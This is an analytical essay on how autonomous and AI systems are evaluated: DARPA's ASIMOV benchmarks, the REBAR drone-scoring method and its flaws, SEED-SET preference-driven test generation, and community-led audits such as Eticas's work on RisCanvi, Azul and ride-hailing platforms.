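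DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA told applicants to start from the Defense Department's five principles for AI and break each down into attributes, behaviours and observable data. It limited the work to military doctrine, the law of war, rules of engagement and "ethical standards that can be enumerated". The benchmarks were to focus on autonomous weapons, which DARPA considers the hardest case. Following the commander's intent is a central part of what DARPA calls military operational values.

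DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks. *Coverage* is the share of scenarios that a benchmark can measure, and must reach 80% in the first year and 95% in the second. *Repeatability* is the share of trials in which the benchmark returns the correct level despite small changes in the scenario. If 50 similar scenarios produce the same scores 30 times, repeatability is 60%. The repeatability targets are 68% and 95% for the same years.

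A benchmark could meet both targets and still consistently measure the wrong thing. The members of an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications are the most likely to notice. They can comment on how a contractor breaks down the principles and review the results, but their role is only advisory. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" when DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors that December.

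One of the seven is the software company Kitware (2024), which received $3.9 million. Its partners include Duality AI, Charles River Analytics, the University of Pennsylvania and the consultancy David Barnes LLC, all of which have authors on the REBAR paper. Saab, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), holds another of the contracts, and two leaders of that team, Devesh Upadhyay and Chuchu Fan, co-wrote SEED-SET. Both papers credit DARPA in their acknowledgements but do not name a programme. Given the overlap between the teams and the papers, ASIMOV almost certainly funded REBAR and probably funded at least part of SEED-SET.

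### How REBAR turns five principles into 135 observables

REBAR stands for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness. Its five principles come from a 2019 report by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body to the department:

- *Responsible*: people use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the system.
- *Equitable*: organisations take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
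- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit.
- *Reliable*: the system has well-defined uses, and people test its safety and effectiveness within them.
- *Governable*: the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off.

Diller and colleagues then break the principles down into levels modelled on the VCIO chain. They divide each principle into key attributes, such as object detection, each attribute into behaviours, such as detecting objects relevant to the task, and each behaviour into observables, such as detecting a particular vehicle. For a search drone, they identified 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. Items can have more than one parent, so a single attribute may count towards several principles.

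Ethical principles lose part of their meaning when they are turned into simulation tests. Most of the principles are largely about people and organisations, and a record of a simulated flight cannot show whether the developers took steps against bias or whether the operators understand their equipment. An engineer could measure something related, such as whether the drone recognises men and women equally well, but a drone might do well on that by luck, even if its developers took no deliberate steps. The principle of being governable depends instead on a working off switch, and Diller and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot measure how reliable a hardware kill switch is.

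With the observables in place, a test proceeds like this:

1. The user describes the mission and the scenario in ordinary English, for example "one or two vehicles, 20 to 40 metres away".
2. A large language model converts the description into settings for the simulator.
3. Software creates variations by changing conditions such as the weather, the quality of the GPS signal or the number of bystanders. It can produce tens of thousands of them.
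4. The drone's own software flies the mission in each simulated variation.
5. REBAR reads the logs, determines which observables the drone achieved and combines the results into a score.

The method needs access to the system's internal workings as well as its final decisions, so it would not work on a weapon whose manufacturer does not allow access to the software. DARPA anticipated this and wants future systems to have "test ports" that expose this information.

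### Rating the difficulty of a test

REBAR gives each observable a difficulty from 0 to 100, using a table of conditions that make it harder to achieve. This is part of the published example for spotting vehicles from the air:

| Condition | Rated 10 | Rated 20 | Rated 30 | Rated 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from solar noon | 0 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 8 |
| Rain level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Fog level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
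| Altitude of the drone | 500 m | 1,100 m | 1,700 m | 6,000 m |

A test's difficulty is the lowest rating among its conditions. For a drone flying at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, with rain at level 1 and fog at level 2, the lowest rating is 20, for rain, so the difficulty is 20. Diller and colleagues reason that a successful trial should certify the drone only to the level of the least difficult condition it faced.

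This way of scoring difficulty avoids overstating successes, but it makes failures hard to interpret. A flight in the thickest fog, at the greatest height and eight hours from noon would have a difficulty of only 10 if it was not raining, so a drone that failed it would appear to have failed an easy test.

The user can also edit the table. If somebody raises the rating for light rain to 40, the difficulty of the flight at 3,000 metres rises from 20 to 30, because fog now has the lowest rating. The drone's score goes up by ten points for the same performance.

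All four conditions in this table affect how well the drone can see, so it is odd to describe them as ethical difficulties. DARPA said in its call that it aimed to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects, although it also listed object detection among the possible observables. There is a case for including detection, since a drone that mistakes a civilian for a soldier can do terrible harm however well it reasons afterwards. But flying in fog is a different kind of challenge from deciding whether to mark a target near a school.

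### Working through a REBAR score

The drone either passes or fails on each observable. To pass the vehicle test, it must detect the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it, with a confidence score of at least 0.35 from its vision software for each detection. The team chose both numbers. A drone that passes receives the difficulty of the test as its score, sometimes adjusted by up to four points for how far its result was from the threshold. If it fails, it gets no score for that observable.

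The score of a behaviour or attribute is the *lowest* score among the items below it that the drone passed. Each also has a "confidence" value, which is the share of items that the drone passed.

The published example has three observables, with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. The first two belong to one behaviour and the third to another. Both behaviours belong to the same key attribute.

| | First run | Second run |
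|---|---|---|
| Observable 1, difficulty 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Observable 2, difficulty 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Observable 3, difficulty 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Score of the first behaviour | 30 (lower of 30 and 80) | 80 (the only pass) |
| Score of the second behaviour | 50 | 50 |
| Score of the key attribute | 30 (lower of 30 and 50) | 50 (lower of 80 and 50) |
| Confidence | 3/3, or 100% | 2/3, or 66.7% |

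The final figures are averages over the two runs. The score is (30 + 50)/2 = 40, and the confidence is (100% + 66.7%)/2 = 83.3%.

The drone did worse in the second run, where it failed the easiest of the three observables, but its score rose from 30 to 50. This happened because REBAR takes the minimum over successes only, so a failure is excluded from the score and affects only the confidence. The AI Ethics Impact Group, by contrast, proposed taking a minimum so that one bad result would lower the whole grade.

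Carrying the example further, with the same three observables and two runs, gives these results:

| What the drone does | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything in both runs | 30 | 100% |
| Fails the easiest observable once | 40 | 83.3% |
| Fails the easiest observable both times | 50 | 66.7% |
| Passes only the hardest observable, both times | 80 | 33.3% |

A reader who saw only the scores would rank these drones in exactly the wrong order. A purchasing officer who required a score of at least 40 would exclude only the drone that passed everything.

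Seeing both numbers helps, but the word "confidence" can mislead. "A score of 40 with 83% confidence" means that the drone passed five of the six checks, but most people would think the testers are 83% sure the drone deserves a 40. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much evidence there is. For a single observable, two passes in two runs give a confidence of 100%, while 199 passes in 200 runs give 99.5%, although the longer test is much stronger evidence. The percentage also doesn't show which check the drone failed, since failing to spot a parked lorry and failing to notice a child would reduce it by the same amount.

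The paper's formula could hide the failure even more completely. It counts the items directly below each node, and both behaviours still had a score in the second run, so the key attribute would have a confidence of two out of two, or 100%. The worked example counts observables instead, which gives two out of three and is the safer method.

Diller and colleagues say they chose this approach because it tracks successes and failures independently at every level. This aim is reasonable, and anyone with the full results can trace a low confidence value to the observable that caused it. A summary for commanders or the public would be safer if it gave the pass rate first and listed the failures by name.

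### What the drone test found

Diller and colleagues tested REBAR on a simulated quadrotor that searches an area for military assets, such as a mobile radar, and reports or marks them. They generated 215 configurations across 12 levels of difficulty by varying the direction of approach, the amount of concealment, and the density and distance of civilians. They report on five of the 43 key attributes: recognising civilians, recognising enemies, detecting objects in general, accomplishing the mission, and not marking targets near bystanders.

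The drone did well on the first four. On the last, its confidence was low even where the difficulty was low, and Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. They drew this conclusion from the confidence values and could not have drawn it from the scores alone.

The finding is useful, and a simple mission success rate would have concealed it. It is also unsurprising. The team describes the drone's search program as simple, and the conditions it lists for engaging a target concern how certain and consistent the identification is, not who is nearby. The test therefore shows that REBAR can catch a fairly obvious omission. It involved one drone program, entirely in simulation, and nobody has yet compared REBAR's scores with how a real drone behaves.

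Building the breakdown also took a lot of work from people who understood both robotics and the military setting. Another kind of machine would need its own breakdown and software for reading the logs. Language models might eventually do some of this, but Diller and colleagues consider keeping them accurate an unsolved problem.

### SEED-SET's two models

SEED-SET addresses cases where a tester has far more possible scenarios than she can simulate and stakeholders may disagree about which results are good. Parashar and colleagues aim to learn what a stakeholder cares about and find the relevant scenarios with as few tests as possible.

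One approach uses two models. An *outcome model* predicts the measurable results of a scenario, such as its cost. A *preference model* predicts how much a stakeholder will like those results. Someone comparing two plans for a power grid can then think about cost and reliability without studying dozens of equipment settings.

Both models are Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown quantity from a few observations by assuming that similar inputs usually give similar results. They also measure how uncertain each estimate is. If a tester has measured the cost of installing four and six batteries, the estimate for five will be fairly certain and the estimate for twenty much less certain. The amount of computation normally grows with the cube of the number of observations, so Parashar and colleagues use an approximation that summarises the data with a smaller set of representative points.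 With 10,000 observations and 100 representative points, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 10,000.

#### Learning from choices between pairs

People find it hard to say that a plan deserves 7.3 out of 10, but they can often say which of two plans they prefer. SEED-SET learns from such choices, using a method that Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani published in 2005. The preference model gives each set of outcomes *y* a hidden value *h*(*y*). The probability that the stakeholder prefers outcomes *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

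Φ( (*h*(*y*₁) − *h*(*y*₂)) / (√2 *λ*) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, and *λ* represents how inconsistent the person's answers are. With *λ* = 1, two outcomes of equal value give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 raises it to 76%, and a difference of 3 to 98%. After each answer, the model adjusts the hidden values to make the choices it has seen more probable.

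The method assumes that people answer truthfully and that their underlying preferences do not change during the test. Real moral preferences are probably not that stable.

#### Choosing the next test

SEED-SET begins with ten random comparisons. After that, it picks each new pair of scenarios by maximising this quantity:

*V*(*x*) = *I*(*g*(*x*); *y* | *D*) + E[ *I*(*h*(*y*); *z* | *D*) + E[*h*(*y*)] ]

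Here *x* is a candidate scenario (in practice, a pair of scenarios chosen together), *g* is the outcome model, *z* is the stakeholder's answer and *D* is the data so far. *I* is mutual information, which is how much the tester expects a new observation to reduce her uncertainty. The outer E averages over the outcomes that *x* might produce under the model, and the inner E averages over the current uncertainty about their value.

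In words, a scenario is worth testing if

- the tester cannot yet predict its measurable results, or
- she cannot yet predict how the stakeholder would judge those results, or
- she expects the stakeholder to rate them highly.

Parashar's online explanation, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, gives a simpler expression for the first of these, ½ Σ log(1 + *σ*²/*η*²), with one term for each measured outcome. *σ* is the model's uncertainty about the outcome and *η* is the noise in the measurement. If the two are equal, the outcome adds about 0.35 to the scenario's total. If the uncertainty is three times the noise, it adds 1.15, so the search favours scenarios where the model's uncertainty is large relative to the noise.

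The simulator then runs both scenarios, an evaluator compares the results, and both models update. In the experiments, the evaluator was GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

### A preference between two power-grid plans

The most detailed case study is about where to install local energy equipment, such as solar inverters and batteries, on a standard test network. In the larger version, with 30 junctions, a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions about location and 20 limits on the voltage support each unit may provide. The simulator measures four outcomes: how even the voltages are (voltage fairness), total cost, how well the plan serves rural or underserved areas (priority), and how well voltages hold up during disturbances (resilience).

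To check whether the search was finding plans that the stakeholder would like, Parashar and colleagues scored each plan as priority minus half of cost. Voltage fairness and resilience had a weight of zero. These two plans are invented:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 3 | 4 |
| Cost | 2 | 3 |
| Voltage fairness | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Resilience | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Preference score | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |

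Plan B scores higher. But if resilience is the share of time that voltages stay within safe limits during disturbances, B's resilience is only 70%, compared with 98% for A. The rural residents whom B is meant to favour might well prefer A, but the score does not account for their preferences.

GPT-4o received a slightly different rule, which was to choose the plan with higher priority unless the two priorities were within 0.5 of each other, in which case it should choose the plan with lower cost. It would also choose B here. But if B's cost were 5 instead of 3, its score would fall to 1.5, below A's, while the rule would still favour B because its priority is a full point higher. Parashar and colleagues therefore graded the search with a formula that can rank plans differently from the rule GPT-4o was given. They checked the formula against a ranking built from many more of GPT-4o's choices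 and found that the trends roughly matched.

A more basic oddity of this case study is that no autonomous system makes a plan for the test to examine. The "scenario" is the energy plan itself, and the stated goal is to find plans with high value to the stakeholder. This is closer to using the software to design a grid than to auditing a machine's design.

### The other case studies and the results

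The remaining simulations look more like tests. In each case the search tries to satisfy whatever preference the researchers put into GPT-4o's instructions:

| Case study | What the search varies | What the simulator measures | What GPT-4o should prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Location and settings of energy equipment | Voltage fairness, cost, priority, resilience | High priority, then low cost |
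| Firefighting drone | Layout of buildings, trees and a petrol station | Damage from chemicals, damage from fire, risk of spread | High chemical damage and high risk of spread |
| Route planning | Start and destination | Closeness to pedestrians and schools, length | High values for both |

"Preferred" means desirable in the power-grid study and harmful in the other two, where the researchers wanted difficult cases that would stress the system. The formula steers the search towards outcomes with a high value, so an auditor looking for failures has to tell the stand-in to prefer bad results. If she instead asks it what a community would like, as in the power-grid study, the search will favour the system's successes.

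The firefighting drone had to decide for each building whether to spray retardant or keep looking. Parashar and colleagues recorded one circular flight and reused it for every layout, so the tests varied what was on the ground but not how the drone flew. In the three layouts the paper illustrates, the drone's route never brought the museum into view.

SEED-SET did better than random selection in every simulation. It also outperformed a single Gaussian process used to predict preferences directly from the scenario's settings, which worked on the small power grid but not on the one with 40 settings. Two other methods, which learn a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios, failed on both grids, though Parashar and colleagues point out that those methods are designed for accurate prediction, not for generating tests. The closest competitor was one of four versions of an existing technique,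 Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration. Its results followed a similar path to SEED-SET's but levelled off at a lower value. This comparison covered only the small grid.

SEED-SET found up to twice as many "optimal" test cases as the alternatives and covered up to 1.25 times as much of the search space. A test case is optimal if its preference score is in the top tenth, so the count again depends on the researchers' formula. MIT News changed "up to" twice as many to "more than" twice as many. None of the comparisons included an experienced test engineer choosing scenarios by hand.

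Changing the stakeholder changed the tests. The search moved toward plans with good rural coverage and high cost when the stakeholder cared about priority, and toward cheap plans with poor coverage when the stakeholder cared about cost. In a more elaborate version, Parashar and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find a fair compromise among a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator. When they removed one word, "cost", from the utility operator's list of concerns, the search moved to plans with higher costs and better coverage for underserved areas.

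#### Nobody was asked

SEED-SET's human stakeholders were all simulated, and the paper states that it involved no research with human subjects. The researchers wrote each stakeholder's preferences into a prompt, which GPT-4o used to compare outcomes. The community advocate's prompt contained only the words "fairness" and "priority". Over many comparisons, the preference model learned a rule that the researchers had already written down in a few sentences.

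Parashar and colleagues defend using a language model as a stand-in because human experts cost money and may be biased. MIT News quotes Parashar as saying that people become tired and inconsistent after seeing hundreds of scenarios. In the firefighting study, the average preference score stayed between 5.2 and 5.4 when the team changed the model, the wording of the prompt and the randomness of the answers. This shows that the results do not depend much on those choices, but not that the model would agree with a firefighter or a resident.

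The only comparison with real choices used an old data set on travel between Sydney and Melbourne, a task quite different from judging whether a power plan is fair. Given 12 travellers as examples, the language model had to choose which of two profiles was more likely to fly. The profiles it chose resembled the real air travellers in party size and travel time, but their average waiting time was 87 minutes, compared with 47 in the data. The researchers attribute this difference to their simulator generating too many long waits.

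*How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* notes that real people could replace GPT-4o without changing the rest of the method. The researchers still need a user study to find out whether the scenarios would help anyone make a real decision.

### Who decides what

Both methods can run thousands of tests automatically, but people make the important choices before the first one starts.

| Choice | REBAR | SEED-SET |
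|---|---|---|
| Which values count | The US Defense Department, through its five principles | The researchers, guided by earlier literature |
| What to measure | The contractor's engineers and specialists | The researchers, before testing begins |
| How much each measure counts | Nobody sets weights; the lowest passed difficulty becomes the score | The stakeholder, through choices between pairs; GPT-4o in the experiments |
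| What counts as a pass | The engineers, separately for each observable | No pass mark |
| Which situations to test | The user describes them and software varies them | The formula, steered by the stakeholder's preferences |
| What to do with the result | The military user | The people running the test |

REBAR gives no role to civilians who live where the drone will fly, apart from whatever ASIMOV's advisory group says on their behalf. The argument for this is that the armed forces are legally responsible for their weapons and should test them against the rules that bind them, but the institution under scrutiny can also change those rules. In January 2026 the department issued a new AI strategy, and Defense One (2026) reports that its section on "Responsible AI" is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The principles have survived so far. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*,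 an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still describes Responsible AI as the way the department puts its ethical principles into practice. If the department dropped "equitable" from those principles, a benchmark built on them could also drop everything under that principle, and a drone's overall result might improve.

SEED-SET gives stakeholders more influence, at least in principle. They decide how to weigh one outcome against another, and their answers determine which scenarios the tester examines. An auditor who used only the cost-conscious stakeholder's preferences would therefore see few scenarios that were informative about rural coverage, and might reasonably conclude that there were no problems to find.

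Stakeholders still cannot add a metric. SEED-SET requires a complete list of metrics before testing begins, and Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be inaccurate if the list is incomplete. Suppose two power plans have the same cost, priority, voltage fairness and resilience, but one puts a humming bank of batteries beside a primary school. The preference model would treat the plans as identical and predict that parents are equally likely to choose either. The parents would have no way to report the noise, however many comparisons they answered.

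## Audits led by affected communities

In audits led by affected communities, the people a system affects, or an organisation they trust, help choose which system to audit, decide what to look for and collect the evidence. Technical auditors work alongside them. A community-led audit of the power plan, for example, would begin with the parents' complaint about the batteries.

In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum argue that affected people should lead audits because they deal with the system every day and know its quirks, its effects on them and the setting in which it operates, while auditors test the hypotheses that occur to them. They add that whoever chooses the criteria also decides which harms count, and that audits usually include affected people only as data. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also want audits to give these people evidence they can use in a campaign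 or a lawsuit. All three belong to the Eticas Foundation, a nonprofit founded by Galdon-Clavell, who also co-wrote the criticism of New York's hiring audits.

### From everyday auditing to organised audits

Users were testing systems informally long before anyone wrote a method for it. In 2020, for example, Twitter users posted test photos suggesting that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, a 2021 paper by Shen and colleagues, examined how ordinary users uncover harmful behaviour by algorithms this way. O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson cite it in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* as one of several studies in which users found harms that formal testing had missed.

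Researchers have since built tools to turn such discoveries into more systematic evidence. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes one called IndieLabel, for checking software that detects toxic comments. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale, and in about 30 seconds the tool trains a model to predict how she would rate a much larger set. She can then pick a topic and see where the software departs from her standard. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues designed auditing tools with educators in Hawai‘i.

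Some companies have also tried involving users in audits. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) draws on the experience of 12 industry practitioners who had done so. Three of them had acted on their own initiative, to help argue for fixes inside their companies. *WeAudit* (2025) warns of unequal power between users who audit a system and the practitioners who build it.

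Most developers involve affected communities much less than a community-led audit would. In a survey reported by *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of practitioners said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Developers mostly brought in outsiders to test prototypes or usability, after they had made many of the main decisions.

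### The Eticas method

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues divide a community-led audit into nine steps:

1. **Choose a system.** Community members describe what is harming them, and the auditors check whether outsiders could study it.
2. **Study the context.** The partners find out how the system works and what it may do to people, through interviews and research into the technology and the law.
3. **Map the stakeholders.** A personnel officer uses CV-screening software, for instance, but the applicants bear its effects.
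4. **Assess feasibility.** The auditors establish which data they can legally obtain.
5. **Build alliances.** They bring in civil-society organisations that affected people already trust.
6. **Design the audit.** The partners agree on the questions, methods and timetable, and on how the community will use the results.
7. **Collect the data.** Participants give written consent after learning what the auditors will collect and where it will go.
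8. **Analyse the data.** Community members may lead on questions about their own experience, while the auditors explain the technical parts.
9. **Recommend and publish.** The partners propose remedies and produce a report or other material that the community can use.

Either the auditors or the community can start an audit. Eticas advises them to plan for what follows, such as a lawsuit or an alliance with other groups, since this affects what evidence they need.

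The sixth step determines much of the community's influence. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank seven methods from the most participation to the least:

| Method | What happens | The community's part |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental user | Real people use the system in a planned way | Helps to design the experiment and carries it out |
| Crowdsourcing | People donate data from their normal use | Supplies the data |
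| Ethnography | Researchers observe and interview people | Shares its experiences |
| Comparative output | Auditors compare predictions with actual outcomes, or one system with another | Supplies records, if it has any |
| Sock puppet | Auditors use invented accounts | Suggests realistic profiles |
| Scraping | Auditors send repeated queries and collect the answers | Advises and observes |
| Code audit | Auditors read the source code and training data | Advises and observes |

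Affected people also have a legal power that auditors lack. Article 15 of the EU's data protection law entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. If enough of them request their data and pool it, an auditor can study records that the company would otherwise withhold.

Eticas publishes code and data from its audits on GitHub so others can repeat the work. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend removing anything that could identify participants, including the highest and lowest values.

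### Four audits by Eticas

A 2026 guide by Eticas, announced in its *Latest News*, collects cases from four countries and nearly a decade of work. Most of what follows comes from Eticas's own accounts of its work, so outside evidence is important where it exists.

#### Parole in Catalonia

RisCanvi, a tool that the Catalan prison service has used since 2009, estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter their findings into a program, which returns a high, medium or low risk. Justice professionals make the final decision on parole, but their assessment usually matches the program's. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that the tool affected about 7,713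 people as of 2022.

Eticas worked with Irídia, an organisation that defends prisoners' rights. Irídia helped develop the method, identified the people to approach, gained their trust and conducted the interviews. The partners wanted to know both how accurately the tool predicted and how prisoners and staff experienced it. They found that prisoners, whom the tool affected most, knew the least about it. Prison workers said they did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict it.

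Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that staff changed the program's result in fewer than 5% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether they deferred to the program or agreed with it, but the interviews make deference more likely.

The statistical part of the audit is weaker. Eticas had almost no public data on how the prisons used RisCanvi, so it worked from data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015 and concluded that the tool was unreliable. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led RisCanvi's design, replied that the tool had changed substantially since then. In 2016 it began to distinguish between types of reoffending. He believes this reduced the number of prisoners wrongly classed as likely to reoffend, but the 2015 data cannot be used to test this.

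The Spanish firm Dribia had better access and examined different questions. It analysed the justice ministry's data from 2015 to 2020 and found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, Desmarais reports. But it also found that RisCanvi underestimated the risk that women and young people would harm themselves. The audit is probably *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), an 87-page report from the Departament de Justícia, Drets i Memòria. Dribia's data were much better suited to judging the predictions, but no measure of predictive accuracy or group bias could have revealed that prisoners did not know about the tool.

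#### Face analysis and Down syndrome

Azul, a tool from Zurich Insurance, uses a webcam to estimate a customer's age, body mass index (BMI) and smoking status, and then quotes a price for life insurance. Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023) compared Azul's results for 20 people with Down syndrome, recruited through the support organisation Cedown Jerez, with its results for 20 other people.

| | With Down syndrome | Without Down syndrome |
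|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 men, 8 women | 9 men, 11 women |
| Average error in age | 7.19 years | 4.45 years |
| Average error in BMI | 3.82 points | 2.98 points |

Azul estimated that a 23-year-old woman with Down syndrome was 5 and that a 24-year-old was 8. These two women account for 34 of the roughly 144 years of error in their group. Without them, the group's average error would fall to 6.1 years, still above the comparison group's but much closer to it. Azul also prompts customers to confirm its estimates before it gives a price, so a wrong age would matter less if they corrected it.

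Eticas also tested the open-source software DeepFace, which recognised 43% of women with Down syndrome as women, compared with 80% of other women. But the comparison photos were of celebrities, and the model had learned age and gender largely from celebrity photos, which may explain part of the gap.

The community had less say here than in the prison audit. Cedown Jerez's members donated data, but the measures followed from what Azul estimates, and Eticas held its preliminary interviews with four specialists. The partnership contributed the comparison itself, which New York's hiring audits, for example, lack because they leave out disability. An audit that compared only men and women would also hide these errors, since the two extreme cases would raise the average error among 1,000 women by less than two weeks.

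The report also shows how hard it is to protect participants in a small study. It names the local organisation and gives the exact ages of two of the eight women, which is hard to reconcile with Eticas's later advice about extreme values.

#### Ride-hailing prices and taxi drivers

Taxi drivers came closer to leading an audit. Taxi Project 2.0, a Barcelona association that defends the taxi trade, worked with Eticas and the group Observatorio TAS on Eticas' *Adversarial Audit of ride hailing platforms* (2024). They examined whether Uber, Cabify and Bolt set prices independently.

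Eticas' *(Un)Fairness in Mobility* reports signs that the three companies' pricing algorithms were colluding on some of the most important routes in Andalusia and Madrid. It also concludes that Uber's algorithm can discriminate by neighbourhood, making rides less accessible in low-income areas.

An official standard covered the drivers' main concern, because competition law prohibits price-fixing. Taxi Project had commissioned or carried out the research partly to prepare a complaint, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms*, and filed the complaint in May 2024. CNMC's *Acuerdo de no incoación y archivo de las actuaciones* (2025) records that Spain's competition authority closed the case without opening proceedings, after its investigators saw no signs of an infringement. Prices may move together because of collusion or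 because three companies are responding to the same conditions, such as a rainstorm. Taxi drivers compete with these companies, so they know the market in detail but also have a commercial reason to find fault.

#### Ride-hailing in Roma neighbourhoods

In a later audit, Eticas examined whether ride-hailing companies gave Roma neighbourhoods worse service or different prices. It first had to locate these neighbourhoods, but public records were inadequate because many Roma people live in informal, temporary settlements and distrust official censuses. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, supplied its own data on their locations.

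The audit was still in progress when Galdon-Clavell and colleagues described it in January 2025, and they gave no results. Poor service in these neighbourhoods would not prove discrimination without a comparison with similar neighbourhoods nearby. If rides were unavailable 20% of the time in the Roma settlements, the difference would mean little if the figure elsewhere were 18%, but the companies would need to explain it if the figure were 5%. An official citywide average would not show service in these settlements separately, and a regulator would need the foundation's map to measure it.

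### The Glasgow project and its CHI study

In Britain, researchers are trying to build tools that would let people without technical training conduct audits themselves. The University of Glasgow leads the Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) project, which began in May 2024 and will run for 47 months. It involves seven universities and 25 partners, including Public Health Scotland and Nokia Bell Labs. Its subjects include hate speech detection, museum records and Wikipedia articles written with AI.

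Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues' *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (2026), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, examines two predictive systems. NHS Scotland uses the first, SPARRA, to predict which patients will need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, the School Attachment Monitor, is a prototype that helps psychologists assess the bond between children aged 5 to 9 and their carers. The 17 participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026). In a series of workshops, they identified the systems' possible effects, discussed how to measure them and suggested how auditing tools should work.

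*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the three SPARRA workshops in more detail. The researchers chose 12 people from 96 applicants, giving priority to under-represented groups. Participants named possible harms, which the researchers condensed into a list of seven. The harm participants judged most important was that patients with poor access to resources might receive inaccurate scores and so be diagnosed late.

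This harm was much harder to measure than to identify. Participants proposed comparing the average SPARRA scores of patients who had poor access to resources and those who didn't, using income or employment to indicate access. SPARRA's data include neither, so nobody could calculate the metric without collecting more information.

A system can also satisfy the metric while underestimating one group's risk. Suppose 20% of poorer patients and 10% of other patients will need emergency treatment, but the system gives both groups an average risk of 10%. The scores are equal, but the system has missed half of the poorer group's need. Comparing each group's predicted risk with its actual admissions would expose the error. The participants had identified a plausible harm but needed a statistician's help to measure it, which is a separate issue from whether lay people judge consistently.

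Participants said they felt daunted by having to choose metrics, but step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics helped. They also wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and to have a third verdict for effects that neither passed nor failed. Some of the effects they named were missing from existing lists of AI harms, which supports the argument that affected people notice things that experts overlook. The study did not test whether such audits improve a system.

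If researchers include a list of harms and metrics in this support, participants may end up choosing among the researchers' ideas. O'Hara and colleagues present PHAWM's method as a diagram that guides the auditor through steps suited to the kind of system she is examining and how much access she has. They use the word "event" instead of "harm", partly because harm is subjective and events can be good or bad. But they define an event as having associated metrics, and a tool that enforced this strictly would exclude harms that nobody yet knows how to measure.

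### Cost, pay and small samples

Community-led audits take time and money, and paying participants is usually the smallest expense. The researchers paid £40 per person for each two-hour SPARRA workshop, a total of £1,240 for three workshops attended by 12, 10 and 9 people. Recruiting participants, running the sessions and analysing the results required skilled staff, and PHAWM as a whole has 39 academics, researchers and doctoral students. PHAWM's supporters can argue that its tools will be reusable. Eticas has also written a step-by-step guide for people without inside access to a system, which Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025) describes as a practical toolkit. Even with these resources, auditors would have to build trust with groups that have good reason to avoid outsiders.

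Users who find faults for free are doing work that a company would otherwise pay testers to do. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues criticise crowdsourced audits and companies' "bounty" competitions for placing the burden on individuals, who may lack the skills to build a case. They propose sharing the work with auditors and established organisations, which eases the burden but does not guarantee anyone a wage. PHAWM's payments of £20 an hour are a better answer, though the rate may look modest if the developer profits from the result. Patrizia Di Campli San Vito, one of the CHI study's first authors, has suggested that participatory auditing could be "a potential new selling point for AI".

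Twenty people are too few for an audit to measure a modest difference reliably. In the Azul study, the average age errors of the two groups differed by 2.7 years. If individual errors in each group had a standard deviation of 5 years, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 years either way, so chance could explain the difference.

A small audit may be enough to discover a serious problem. If a fault affects one in ten members of a group, the chance of seeing it among 20 people is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance falls to 18%, so an audit that finds nothing among 20 people offers little reassurance. A small audit can establish that a tool sometimes mistakes a grown woman for a five-year-old, and a larger one can find out how often this happens.

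### Dependence on technical partners

Communities that cannot analyse data themselves have to trust the auditors who do it for them. In response, Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend that communities and auditors learn from each other, and that auditors publish their code and explain their analysis. Another expert could then check the work, but a prisoner or a taxi driver would still need to find that expert.

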